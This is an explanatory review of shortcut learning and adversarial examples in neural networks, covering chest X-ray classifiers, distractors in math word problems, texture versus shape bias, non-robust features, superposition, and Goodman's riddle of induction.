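*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) gives figures for a well-known case, a network trained to detect pneumonia on X-rays from two sources. About 34% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai in New York showed pneumonia, against about 1% of those from the National Institutes of Health. The study measured how often the network gave a higher score to an X-ray with pneumonia than to one without, so guessing would give 0.5 and perfect ranking would give 1. The network got 0.93 on new X-rays from the same two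 sources but only 0.82 on X-rays from Indiana University. Ranking the X-rays by hospital alone would have given 0.86 on the first two sources.

Networks can identify which hospital a scan came from almost perfectly, for example from a metal token in the image. But the network still scored 0.82, well above guessing, at a hospital that had supplied no training data, so it had probably learned something about pneumonia as well as about hospitals. The ordinary test score couldn't separate the two. Geirhos and colleagues therefore go a little too far when they describe the network as making reasonably good predictions "without learning much about pneumonia".

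More examples of this problem appeared during the COVID-19 pandemic, because researchers often had to get their positive and negative X-rays from different places. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found that systems which seemed accurate did much worse on X-rays from new hospitals. The systems relied partly on cues such as text markers at the edge of the image and the patient's position.

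Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, recreated the situation of the early pandemic by combining 2,597 older X-rays from the National Institutes of Health, all without COVID-19, with 535 from a newer public collection that contained both positive and negative cases. Their classifier's accuracy, averaged over positive and negative cases, was 88.6%. It classified all the older X-rays correctly, but on the newer collection its accuracy was 75.2%, and it gave 40% of the patients without COVID-19 a positive result. The lower figure is the better guide to the classifier's usefulness, since a hospital would have to tell apart patients whose X-rays came from the same machines.

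### Clever Hans

Researchers use "Clever Hans effect" for any case where a system gets the right answer for the wrong reason. The name, which Kauffmann and colleagues use in their title, comes from a horse that seemed to do simple sums. *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) recounts that Hans was taking cues from his master rather than doing arithmetic. The same paper describes a network trained on a standard collection of photographs in which many of the horse pictures had a watermark. The network had learned to use the watermark to recognise horses.

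Earlier work on the effect had mostly looked at networks trained on labelled examples. Kauffmann and colleagues looked at unsupervised learning, in which a network learns from data without labels for the task and forms a general representation that other programs can build on. They traced the similarity between two images' representations back to pairs of places in the images. For two X-rays of patients with COVID-19, the similarity came largely from text printed on both images, which helps explain the high rate of false alarms.

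The researchers found that general-purpose image networks also relied on similarly irrelevant cues. CLIP represented two garbage trucks as similar because both pictures had a logo in the corner. A classifier built on CLIP sorted eight kinds of truck with 85.0% accuracy, which fell to 80.5% when the researchers added the logo to every picture. Two other networks, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, responded to people in pictures of fish and hardly at all to the fish. On test pictures that all included people, accuracy at telling kinds of fish apart fell from 82.2% to 78.6% for SimCLR and from 83.1% to 75.6% for Barlow Twins.

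These drops are modest, so the networks must also have learned a good deal about trucks and fish. The unwanted features are shortcuts for recognizing those objects, but they were useful for the tasks the networks were trained on. CLIP is trained to match pictures with text, and printed words help greatly with that. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn to match different crops of the same picture, and a person in the middle is often enough to identify the match.

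Programs much simpler than deep networks can also rely on shortcuts. Kauffmann and colleagues tested one that detects faulty products by measuring how much a picture differs from stored pictures of good ones. It missed 4% of the defects. When they switched to a better method of shrinking the pictures, which removed some fine-grained artefacts, it missed 26%, because it had been relying partly on those artefacts.

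### Irrelevant details in word problems

A ruler in a photograph is easy to see, but it is harder to guess from a text which features a language model uses. Researchers have mostly looked for shortcuts in these models by adding details that shouldn't matter. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) contains the best-known example, a problem about counting kiwis that Mitchell cites. The problem mentions that five of the kiwis are small, which doesn't affect the correct total of 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted those five and answered 185.

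Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular collection of school maths problems, into templates with changeable names and numbers, and made 50 versions of each. When they added an irrelevant detail to the questions, some models did drastically worse. They suggest that the training data contained only problems in which every piece of information was needed, so the models had learned to turn each statement into an operation. For example, models tended to treat any mention of a discount as a multiplication, whatever the question asked. If their explanation is right, using every number is a shortcut like the ruler, because it works in nearly every textbook problem but has little to do with understanding the question.

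Showing the models eight solved versions of the same question that left out the irrelevant detail usually didn't help, although a few of the weaker models improved a lot. The researchers concluded that the models were matching patterns from their training data instead of reasoning.

Some of the added details were arguably relevant, though. One question is how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. Both o1-mini and o1-preview left the donated items out of the calculation. The researchers count this as an error, but a person might also wonder why the donation was mentioned if it made no difference. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* tested newer models on questions of this kind and scored those with truly irrelevant details separately.

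Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, rebuilt the test because the original questions with irrelevant details had never been released, and they added harmless sentences as a control. Llama 3.3 70B solved 95.0% of the plain problems, 94.1% with a harmless sentence that had no number, 89.8% with a harmless sentence that contained the same number as the distracting detail, and 78.0% with the distracting detail itself. Making the problem longer barely lowered accuracy and adding a spare number lowered it somewhat, but most of the drop came from a number that looked as if it belonged in the calculation.

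To find where in the network the error arose, the researchers ran the model on a problem with a distracting detail, which it got wrong, and on a version with a harmless sentence instead, which it got right. Then, one layer at a time, they copied the internal activity for the question from the successful run into the failed one. Up to layer 22 of 80, this fully restored the model's probability for the correct answer. By layer 36 it had almost no effect, so the error arose between those layers. Other tests suggested that the model selects which operations to carry out in these layers, after stripping away the names and before filling in the numbers.

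In these layers, the researchers identified 297 *attention heads*, small components that move information from one part of the text to another. When they switched these heads off, the model's accuracy on problems it normally solved fell to 2%, while switching off 297 random heads elsewhere left it at 98%. Some of the heads made the model less likely to use the distracting detail. Doubling their output corrected 51% of the wrong answers, though doubling the output of random heads also corrected 19%.

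Qu and Gomes conclude that the model works through a problem in orderly stages and that an irrelevant detail disrupts one of them. This makes the errors weaker evidence that the model lacks a real procedure, because a real procedure can still have a weak point. It doesn't rule out a shortcut, since a habit of using every number could be what disrupts the plan.

Newer models lose much less. *MGSM-Pro* (Xu, Uemura and colleagues, 2026) contains five versions of 248 school problems in each of nine languages. The last two rows of the table show the English results when an irrelevant sentence was added. These versions also used new names, but changing the names alone made little difference.

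| Questions | Model | Without the detail | With the detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (2024) | Phi-3-mini | 80.7% | 18.0% |
| Original (2024) | GPT-4o | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| Original (2024) | o1-preview | 92.7% | 77.4% |
| Rebuilt (2026) | Gemma 2 9B | 85.9% | 55.6% |
| Rebuilt (2026) | Llama 3.3 70B | 95.0% | 78.0% |
| Multilingual set (2026) | GPT-5 | 96.8% | 93.3% |
| Multilingual set (2026) | Gemini 3 Pro | 98.0% | 96.2% |

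GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro got these scores with extended reasoning at its lowest setting, and neither is still its company's newest model. But the size of the drop depends on the distraction as well as the model, and some of the improvement probably comes from milder questions. GPT-4.1, an older model, lost only about five points on the multilingual set. Gemma 2 9B got 22.3% on the original questions with irrelevant details and 55.6% on the rebuilt ones, although the two studies also prompted it differently.

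Other distractions still do more harm. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) added misleading material written specially for each question. The average score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro over eleven tests fell from 77.8 to 48.0, but its score on a set of competition maths problems fell only from 87.7 to 83.2. In *DAGGER* (2026), small reasoning models lost between 14 and 20 points on Bangla word problems when distractions were added.

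Mirzadeh and colleagues also reported that accuracy fell when they changed only the names and numbers, which would suggest that the models had partly memorised the original questions. That finding has held up less well. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez retested 20 of the models in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) and found a statistically significant change in only eight. The new questions also tended to contain larger numbers, and adjusting for this removed the effect in four of those eight. Larger numbers make the arithmetic harder, so accuracy could fall on such questions even if the models hadn't memorised any answers.

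A problem can also mislead a model by resembling a famous one. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) uses questions that look like well-known riddles but have a plain, literal answer. It also describes a similar effect with pictures. Models that take both images and text respond to a picture that looks like an optical illusion as if it were one, even when it contains no illusion. Assuming that the lines in such a picture are the same length would work well for a model trained on the web, where people seldom post two lines that simply differ in length.

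### Texture and shape

A long-running dispute about shortcuts concerns how networks recognise ordinary objects. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018) showed people and convolutional networks trained on ImageNet pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat's outline with an elephant's wrinkled grey skin. They recorded whether each answer matched the shape or the texture.

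Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape about 96% of the time, compared with 22% for ResNet-50 and 43% for AlexNet. The researchers then repainted the ImageNet photographs in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the category, and trained a new ResNet-50 on them. It chose the shape 81% of the time. So the original ResNet-50 relied on texture because texture predicted the category very well in ordinary photographs, not because the network's design forced it to.

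*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) finds three faults in the way the first experiment tested this. The "texture" in the pictures also included colour and pieces of outline, so an answer that matched it may not have been due to texture. The texture covered the background as well as the object, which gave it an advantage with networks that add up evidence from the whole picture. And people answered by clicking on icons that showed the outlines of objects, which may have nudged them towards shape.

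Burgert and colleagues weakened one clue at a time, rather than setting two against each other, and measured how much accuracy remained. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps edges. They disrupted the overall shape by cutting each picture into a grid of nine squares and shuffling them. Using a grid of 36 smaller squares also broke up *local shape*, such as the outline of an ear or a wheel. They removed colour by turning the pictures grey. Twenty people and a range of networks sorted the pictures into 16 categories. The table shows the percentage of their original accuracy that the people and networks kept.

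| Observer | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
| ResNet-50, older training | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet-50, newer training | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 95 | 65 | 93 | 97 |
| MobileNetV3 | 80 | 22 | 76 | 86 |
| CLIP (vision transformer) | 96 | 76 | 95 | 98 |

The older ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy with reduced texture but only 28% without local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape and have no built-in bias towards texture. The same design kept 62% without local shape when trained with a newer method, so training caused much of the older version's weakness. MobileNetV3, a later network, did even worse than the older ResNet-50, while CLIP came very close to people in every column.

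The comparison between 80% and 28% is imperfect because the two treatments were not equally severe. Burgert and colleagues measured how much texture and shape remained after treatment, on scales where an untouched picture scores 1. With nearly the same settings as in the experiment, the smoothing filter left a texture score of 0.52, while shuffling 36 squares left a shape score of 0.18. The network might have lost much more accuracy if the filter had removed texture as thoroughly as the shuffling removed shape. The researchers acknowledge that no filter removes one clue completely without affecting the others, and that the edges of shuffled squares may cause errors unrelated to the loss of shape.

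Comparing how the same change to the images affects people and networks avoids this problem. When texture was reduced, people lost 2% of their accuracy and the older ResNet-50 lost 20%, so the network depended on texture more than people did. It also depended more on local shape, and by a wider margin. The first experiment correctly showed that the network used clues differently from people, but texture was only part of the difference.

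Networks also rely on different features for different kinds of images. In further tests, networks trained on aerial and satellite images depended heavily on texture, and most of those trained on medical images depended on colour. These may well be the intended features, since fields and housing estates look like textures from above and colour often matters in a diagnosis.

### Preferring a clue and relying on it

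The two experiments measured different things. Setting clues against each other shows which one a network *prefers*, while taking a clue away shows how far the network *relies* on it. A network can prefer a clue without relying on it much. For example, it could go by the elephant skin in nearly every mixed picture and still recognise a cat perfectly well from its outline when there is no elephant skin.

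A network can also rely on a cue without preferring it. For example, it might need both an outline and a texture to answer confidently, but slightly favour the texture when the two disagree. A test of preference would make the outline seem unimportant, even though the network would fail without it.

Which test matters more depends on how the network will be used. A hospital that is about to put rulers in all its pictures needs to know what the network does when a misleading cue is present, which is closer to a question about preference. If the hospital is about to stop using rulers, it needs to know how well the network performs without them, which is a question about reliance.

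### Frankensteins

Neither of these experiments fully tests whether a network takes account of how an object's parts fit together. In *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape perception*, Baker and Elder (2022) studied this with animal silhouettes, which have an outline but no internal colour or texture. They took the silhouettes apart and reassembled them the wrong way round. These "Frankensteins" keep nearly all of the small curves of the original outline, but the animal's overall shape is wrong.

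People were worse at recognising the Frankensteins than the normal silhouettes. The networks did about equally well on both, so they seemed to use the small curves and not the arrangement. Making the networks' training or design more like the brain did not make them sensitive to the arrangement.

The rearrangement in this experiment made people perform worse but did not affect the networks. In the experiment by Burgert and colleagues, however, people kept 97% of their accuracy after the researchers shuffled nine large squares of a photograph. The two results are compatible because a piece of a photograph can show an eye or a patch of fur, which is often enough to identify an animal without its overall shape. A silhouette leaves people with little except the arrangement, and they evidently use it. So people can use a feature that these networks lacked or did not use, even though both may identify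 the same photograph correctly.

The networks' steady scores on the Frankensteins may not show robustness. A high score on altered pictures is good only if the alteration shouldn't affect the answer, and it isn't obvious that a picture of a rearranged bear should still be labeled a bear.

### What a shortcut shows

Standard networks will confidently label certain abstract patterns "guitar", although the patterns look nothing like the photographs they were trained on. Geirhos and colleagues point out that such a network has generalised very widely, but in a way nobody wanted. They think a network that picks up any shortcut has still learned something, namely a regularity that holds for new data from the same source. Some of these regularities are fine patterns that people can't see in an image at all, but many, like the ruler and the printed text, are easy to see if you know to look.

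"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" recommends as much caution about a network's successes as about its failures. It adapts a rule from animal psychology that researchers should not credit a network with a high-level ability if a shortcut would explain its performance equally well. In one example, rats learned to find their way through a maze, apparently by small differences in colour, which was puzzling because rats see colour poorly. They were actually smelling the paint. They had learned something true about the maze, but their success was not evidence of colour vision. A network that links rulers with cancer has likewise learned something true about how dermatologists take photographs, when its designers wanted it to learn about skin.

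## Patterns that predict correctly but that people cannot see

Some patterns in pictures, unlike a ruler beside a mole, are too faint and spread out for people to see. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that ordinary collections of photographs contain many such patterns that predict the right label, and that adversarial examples work because networks have learned to use them. If so, the altered panda contains a pattern that normally goes with gibbons but that people cannot see.

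### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an input into a number. This is broader than the usual sense, because it includes functions that no network computes. They rescale every feature to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so that features are comparable. In the simplest case there are two categories, and the label $y$ is either +1 or −1. A feature is *useful* if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

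$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \geq \rho, \qquad \rho > 0$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the data. A measure of furriness would be useful for telling cats (+1) from cars (−1), since most cats score above the average and most cars below it.

Now suppose that an attacker may add a change $\delta$ to each input, chosen from a set $\Delta$ of allowed changes, such as those too small to notice. The feature is *robustly useful* if it still goes with the label after the worst change in that set:

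$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,\inf_{\delta \in \Delta} \; y \cdot f(x+\delta)\,\right] \geq \gamma, \qquad \gamma > 0$$

A *non-robust feature* is useful on ordinary data, but its worst-case average is negative, so an attacker can make it point to the wrong label more strongly than to the right one. Ordinary training rewards a feature for being useful, whether or not it is robust.

### How small changes add up

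The experiments mostly used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of photographs in ten categories. Each picture is 32 pixels by 32 with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. A feature might multiply each number by a weight of +1 or −1 and add up the results. An attacker who moves every number by 0.01, up where the weight is +1 and down where it is −1, then raises the sum by 3,072 × 0.01, or about 30.7. Each change is less than three of the 256 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. If the numbers moved by 0.01 in random directions, most of the changes would cancel out and the sum would typically shift by only about 0.6.

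Whether 30.7 is a lot depends on how much the sum varies from picture to picture. In an invented example, each weighted value is on average 0.005 above some midpoint in pictures of cats and 0.005 below it in pictures of dogs, with a standard deviation of 0.2. A single value would identify the animal only 51% of the time. But the sum, measured from its midpoint, averages +15.4 for cats and −15.4 for dogs. If the values vary independently, its standard deviation within each group is $0.2 \times \sqrt{3072}$, or about 11.1, and the rule "a positive sum means a cat" is right 92% of the time.

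The same attacker can now push the average cat from +15.4 down to −15.4 and the average dog from −15.4 up to +15.4, so the rule is right 8% of the time. After the rescaling in the definition, the feature's usefulness is 0.81 and its robust usefulness is −0.81. Neighbouring pixels in real photographs tend to vary together, so a real pattern would have to be more complicated, but it could be just as fragile.

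Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, derives that a weighted-sum feature's robust usefulness is its ordinary usefulness minus a penalty. The penalty is the size of the allowed change to the input multiplied by the feature's sensitivity to that change, and it is 1.62 in the example. Goh calls a feature like this one, which combines many individually weak and fragile clues, an *ensemble*.

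Goh also found a loophole in the definition of a useful, non-robust feature. A feature can meet the definition by combining a robust clue, such as the colour of the sky, with a fragile feature unrelated to the label. The combination still predicts the label because of the sky, but an attacker can flip it by changing the fragile part. All of its information about the label comes from something people can see. Goh calls this a *containment*.

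### Removing the fragile patterns

Ilyas and colleagues first tried to remove the non-robust features from CIFAR-10, to see whether ordinary training would then produce a robust network. Nobody has a list of these features, so they used a network to separate them from the robust ones.

They began with *adversarial training*, in which a network learns from pictures that an attack keeps altering to raise the network's loss. The resulting robust network can't rely much on features that the attack can flip. For each training photograph $x$, they then picked another photograph at random, adjusted its pixels until the robust network's last layer before the output responded almost as it did to $x$, and gave the new picture the label of $x$. Because the starting photograph was unrelated to $x$, anything in the new picture that predicts the label should be something the robust network uses. Finally,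 they trained a new network on these pictures in the ordinary way and tested it on real photographs.

As a control, they made another set the same way, but with an ordinary network instead of the robust one. The table gives the percentage of test photographs that each network got right. The size of an attack is the straight-line distance between the original and altered pictures, counting all 3,072 values. If the change is spread evenly, a distance of 0.5 changes each value by about 0.009.

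| How the network learned | No attack | Attack of size 0.25 | Attack of size 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original photographs | 95.3 | 4.5 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial training, original photographs | 90.8 | 82.5 | 70.9 |
| Ordinary training, set made with the robust network | 85.4 | 48.2 | 21.9 |
| Ordinary training, set made with the ordinary network | 87.7 | 0.8 | 0.0 |

The network trained on the robust set was trained without adversarial examples, yet it classified 48.2% of images correctly under the smaller attack, against 4.5% for an ordinary network trained on the original photographs. The weakness therefore depends partly on the data, not only on how networks are built and trained. But the network trained on the robust set was much less robust than the adversarially trained one, and it was about ten points less accurate on unaltered photographs than the ordinary network.

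### Learning from pictures with the wrong labels

The more surprising experiment used a training set in which every label looks wrong to a person. It had four steps:

1. Train a network on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way.
2. For each training picture, pick a target label and make a small adversarial change that gets the network to give that label.
3. Attach the target label to the altered picture. A cat might now carry the label "deer", though it still looks like a cat.
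4. Train a new network from scratch on these pictures alone, and test it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

When Ilyas and colleagues picked the target labels at random, the new network classified 63.3% of the real photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad groups, such as dogs, birds and insects, it got 87.9%. A person could not have learned the categories from these training pictures, because the visible animal had no connection with the label.

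They made the task harder by always moving the label one place along the list of categories, so every cat was labelled "deer" and every deer "dog". The visible shapes now consistently predicted the wrong label. A network that had learned from the shapes would label a real deer "dog", while one that had learned from the faint changes would label it "deer". The new network gave the correct label to 43.7% of the real photographs and the shifted label to 16.2%. It had therefore learned more from the changes that people can't see than from the visible shapes, though it gave about 40% of the photographs neither label.

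The researchers then repeated the procedure, using an adversarially trained network to make the changes. Such a network has few non-robust features for an attack to exploit, so a new network should learn very little from the changes. The new network gave the correct label to only 5.8% of the photographs and the shifted label to 65.5%, as one would expect if it had learned from the visible animals.

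These results suggest why an adversarial example made for one network often fools others. Networks that learn from similar photographs probably find many of the same faint patterns, so a change that flips a shared pattern will affect them all. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training five kinds of network on the set with shifted labels. The kinds that learned the correct categories best were also fooled most often by adversarial examples from the original network.

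### The debate in *Distill*

*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019), one of a set of replies published by the online journal *Distill* in August 2019, showed that some adversarial examples contain no usable pattern. The usual method changes a picture in whatever way pushes one network towards the wrong label. Changing a picture of a dog so that the network labels it an aeroplane might make the picture slightly bluer, which is a real clue because aeroplanes usually appear against the sky. To avoid such clues, Nakkiran trained ten more networks on the same photographs and looked for changes that would fool the original network but not the other ten.

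The new method fooled the target network 98.6% of the time, almost as often as the usual one. But its examples fooled a freshly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for the usual method. A new network also learned nothing about the real categories from them. When Nakkiran repeated the experiment with shifted labels using these examples, the network gave the correct label to 2.5% of real photographs and the shifted label to 75.9%.

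Nakkiran also built a task with no fragile patterns to find. Each picture is all black or all white apart from a little noise, so checking whether it is dark or light is an extremely robust rule, but 10% of the labels are wrong. A network trained on 10,000 pictures until it had memorised the wrong labels too was so fragile that changing each pixel by 0.01 flipped almost all its answers. After a single pass through the data, before it had memorised the wrong labels, it was robust, so in this case the fragility came from overfitting.

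*Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) accepts both results. It explains that the original paper allowed for some adversarial examples to be bugs, and claimed only that fixing the bugs would not remove the problem, because the usual attacks also exploit useful patterns. It also points out that Nakkiran's examples did not transfer to other networks or teach them anything useful, which fits the view that examples transfer because networks share useful patterns. This is a good answer, though it makes the original paper's title look too strong.

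The replies also make it less clear that networks prefer faint patterns to visible ones. Nakkiran reran the shifted-label experiment with the usual attack, limiting the size of the change in two different ways. With a limit on the total distance, the new network gave the correct label to 33.2% of photographs and the shifted one to 27.3%. With a limit on the change to each value, the figures were 23.7% and 40.4%, so the visible animals had more influence than the faint changes. In both cases the network still gave the correct label more often than it would have by guessing, and it could only have learned to do so from the faint changes.

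Goh raised a different worry in *Robust Feature Leakage* (2019). When the target labels are random, the visible features start out with no link to the labels, but an attack that pushes a picture towards "frog" might make it very slightly greener. A new network could then learn from that trace of a visible, robust feature. Goh trained a linear classifier on ten robust features alone. After learning from the set with random labels, it got 23.5% of real photographs right, so some of the original 63.3% may well have come from such traces. (Goh compares the 23.5% with 88%, but that figure is for the ImageNet pictures.) After learning from the set with shifted labels, it got 6.8%, which is worse than guessing, so the shifted-label result is stronger evidence for non-robust features.

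It also deals with the loophole in the definition. If the networks had been using containments, the attack would have flipped only the fragile, useless part of each mixture. The colour of the sky would have stayed the same but been linked to the wrong label, so a new network would have learned the wrong categories.

Eric Wallace, another commentator, suggested that the new network was simply copying the old one. The old network had learned from correct labels, and its knowledge could pass to the new one through the altered pictures. Engstrom and colleagues replied that this is their own hypothesis in different words. The new network could have a different design, so it couldn't be copying the old one's weights. It could only learn the features the old network used, and it would have done badly on real photographs if those features had not been useful there.

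### Other ways of training

All of these networks learned from labelled pictures. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested whether networks trained without labels could also use the non-robust features. Some of the networks learned by matching altered copies of the same picture (contrastive learning, as in SimCLR), some by filling in hidden parts of a picture, and some by removing noise from a picture (diffusion).

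Li and colleagues made robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10 in much the same way as Ilyas and colleagues, and trained networks on each version by several methods. They then measured how accurately a simple classifier could sort pictures using what each network had learned, and divided this by the accuracy of a network trained by the same method on ordinary photographs. A ratio of 1 would mean that nothing useful was missing. The lowest ratio across the methods was 0.791 for the robust version and 0.307 for the non-robust one. Adversarial examples made for a network trained by one method also rarely fooled networks trained by another. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are "paradigm-wise shortcuts", useful under one training method and nearly useless under others.

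Their standard for a real feature is demanding, because the feature has to work under every training method. They also extracted the non-robust features from a network trained with labels, which gave that kind of training an advantage. Networks trained in other ways may rely on faint patterns of their own. Their result also doesn't explain why networks in the experiment with shifted labels learned to classify real photographs from the faint changes. The patterns must be present in those photographs in some form, even if only networks trained with labels make much use of them.

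The study also found that networks that learned from the robust version of the dataset by the other methods were hardly robust at all. Even a network trained on it with labels did poorly against AutoAttack, a more reliable set of attacks than the earlier study had used. So the 48.2% in the table above probably overstates how much robustness a network can get from the data alone.

### Features that share space

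A rival explanation puts the cause in how networks store features. *Superposition* means that a representation holds more features than it has dimensions. Two features fit into two dimensions without affecting each other if their directions are at right angles. Three can't all be at right angles, so the best a network can do is to spread them out at 120 degrees:

$$v_1 = (1,\ 0), \qquad v_2 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\ \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \qquad v_3 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\ -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right)$$

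If feature $i$ is present with strength $a_i$, the representation $h$ is the sum of the vectors $a_i v_i$. To read off feature $j$, the network multiplies $h$ by $v_j$:

$$v_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i \,(v_j \cdot v_i)$$

The network needs the first term, and the other terms are *interference*. Here every $v_j \cdot v_i$ is −0.5, so each feature lowers the reading of the other two by half its own strength.

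| Strengths of features 1, 2 and 3 | Reading of 1 | Reading of 2 | Reading of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only one feature is present, the interference does no harm, because the network can turn negative readings into zero. This makes superposition worthwhile as long as features seldom occur together. But adding moderate amounts of features 2 and 3 halves the reading of feature 1, even though feature 1 hasn't changed. When all three are fully present, the input produces the same readings as an empty one.

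In a large network, an attacker can change one feature substantially by changing many others too slightly to notice. If 80 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.1, strengthening each of them by 0.1 raises the target's reading by 0.8. Small changes add up here as they do across the 3,072 pixel values, but the 80 features need not have any connection with the target in real photographs. They affect it only because the network stores them in the same space.

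Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this idea in toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. The rarer each feature is in the data, the more features the network packs in. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack, except for a dip in vulnerability where the features lined up in opposite pairs. Making the networks more robust through adversarial training also reduced superposition.

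Gorton and Lewis's evidence from a real image network, ResNet18, is less direct because nobody can list its true features. They trained *sparse autoencoders*, which approximate a layer's activity using a small number of features. The autoencoders were more accurate for adversarially trained versions of ResNet18, which suggests that those versions had less superposition. In the last group of layers they examined, ordinary pictures activated about 126 of the autoencoder's features on average, while pictures altered by a strong attack activated about 351, as one would expect if the attack pushes on many features at once. But they had no way to change the amount of superposition in a real network and see whether its robustness changed, so they can't estimate how much of the network's vulnerability to attacks comes from superposition.

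They also suggest an explanation for the mislabelled pictures, which is that the small changes activate combinations of interfering features that are useful in their own right, and a new network can learn from those. This is possible, but they didn't test it.

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) went further and predicted individual attacks. In their artificial task, each input contains evidence for several categories, and the right answer is the category with the most evidence, so the researchers could check that an attack had changed the network's answer without changing the right one. They calculated the best attack from the angles between the stored categories and compared it with the attack that a standard search found. The two attacks pointed in nearly the same direction. Their similarity was between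 0.92 and 0.97, on a scale where 1 is identical and random directions scored 0. When the network had as many dimensions as categories, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

The same study gives another reason why attacks transfer between networks. Ilyas and colleagues would expect transfer because networks find the same patterns in the data. In this experiment, every network had learned the same categories, and transfer depended on whether the networks stored them in the same arrangement. When the evidence for different categories varied independently, each network arranged the categories differently, and 5% of attacks transferred. When the data had strong correlations throughout, the networks arranged them almost identically, and 98% transferred.

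Stevinson and colleagues then compressed the ten CIFAR-10 categories into one narrow layer of a real image classifier. An attack that made the network classify a truck as a car also pushed it towards "ship" and away from "horse". When the layer had only two dimensions, the arrangement of the categories predicted these side effects with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions the correlation fell to 0.16, yet attacks still succeeded. The researchers therefore claim that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but not that every vulnerable network has it. The pixel sum described earlier is a simple example of vulnerability without superposition, because it has only one feature and interference requires at least two.

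In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) tries to combine the two accounts. If adversarial training makes a network give up its non-robust features, the network has fewer features to store and needs less superposition. Elimadi used toy networks like those of Gorton and Lewis, with 30 features designated as robust and 70 as non-robust. At each of four levels of feature rarity, the adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features. At two of those levels, a network with ordinary training kept all 100.

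The match is perfect, but the experiment's design made it likely. "Non-robust" here means only that a feature is faint. Elimadi multiplied the robust features by 6 and the others by 0.2, and let the attack change each input by a tenth of its average size. That change is roughly five times the largest value a faint feature could have, so the attack could exceed any of them. The networks also had no labels to predict, so the 70 features were not useful in Ilyas and colleagues' sense. The explanation may still be right. If so, the two accounts describe different stages of the same process, in which the data supplies many faint but useful patterns and a network has to crowd its representation to use them.

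Some disagreement would remain about what makes a feature robust. Ilyas and colleagues think it depends on the data and on which changes the attacker may make. Stevinson and colleagues think it also depends on how the network stores the feature, so the same feature could be robust in one network and fragile in another that gives it less room.

### Green, grue and lens flare

Even if a faint pattern predicts the label "cat" in new photographs, it is unclear whether a network that uses it has discovered something about cats or only about pictures of cats. Buckner connects this question to the philosopher Nelson Goodman's "new riddle of induction".

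Every emerald that anyone has examined has been green, so we expect the next one to be green. Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are green before some future time $t$ or blue after it, so every emerald so far has also been grue. The evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two disagree about emeralds after $t$. Nobody takes the second seriously, though it is hard to say why. "Grue" seems artificial to us because its definition mentions a time, but "green" would seem artificial for the same reason to someone who had grown up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen". They would define "green" as grue before $t$ and bleen afterwards. Goodman concluded that we prefer "green" only because it is established in our habits of description.

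The pictures with shifted labels present a similar problem. The rule "animals that look like cats are deer" fits every training picture, and so does a rule based on the faint changes. The two rules disagree only about new, unaltered photographs. A person would choose the rule about looks without noticing the other. The network relied more on the faint pattern, which happened to classify real photographs more accurately.

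W. V. Quine answered Goodman by appealing to evolution. Some similarities stand out to us because noticing them helped our ancestors survive, and this gives us some reason to trust them. Buckner points out that this argument doesn't count against the features we fail to notice. Our ancestors didn't need to understand protein folding to survive, so evolution didn't prepare us for it. Quine expected mature sciences to replace our inborn sense of similarity with whatever classifications worked best. If a network's faint patterns led to better predictions and more control over nature, his reasoning would favour using them.

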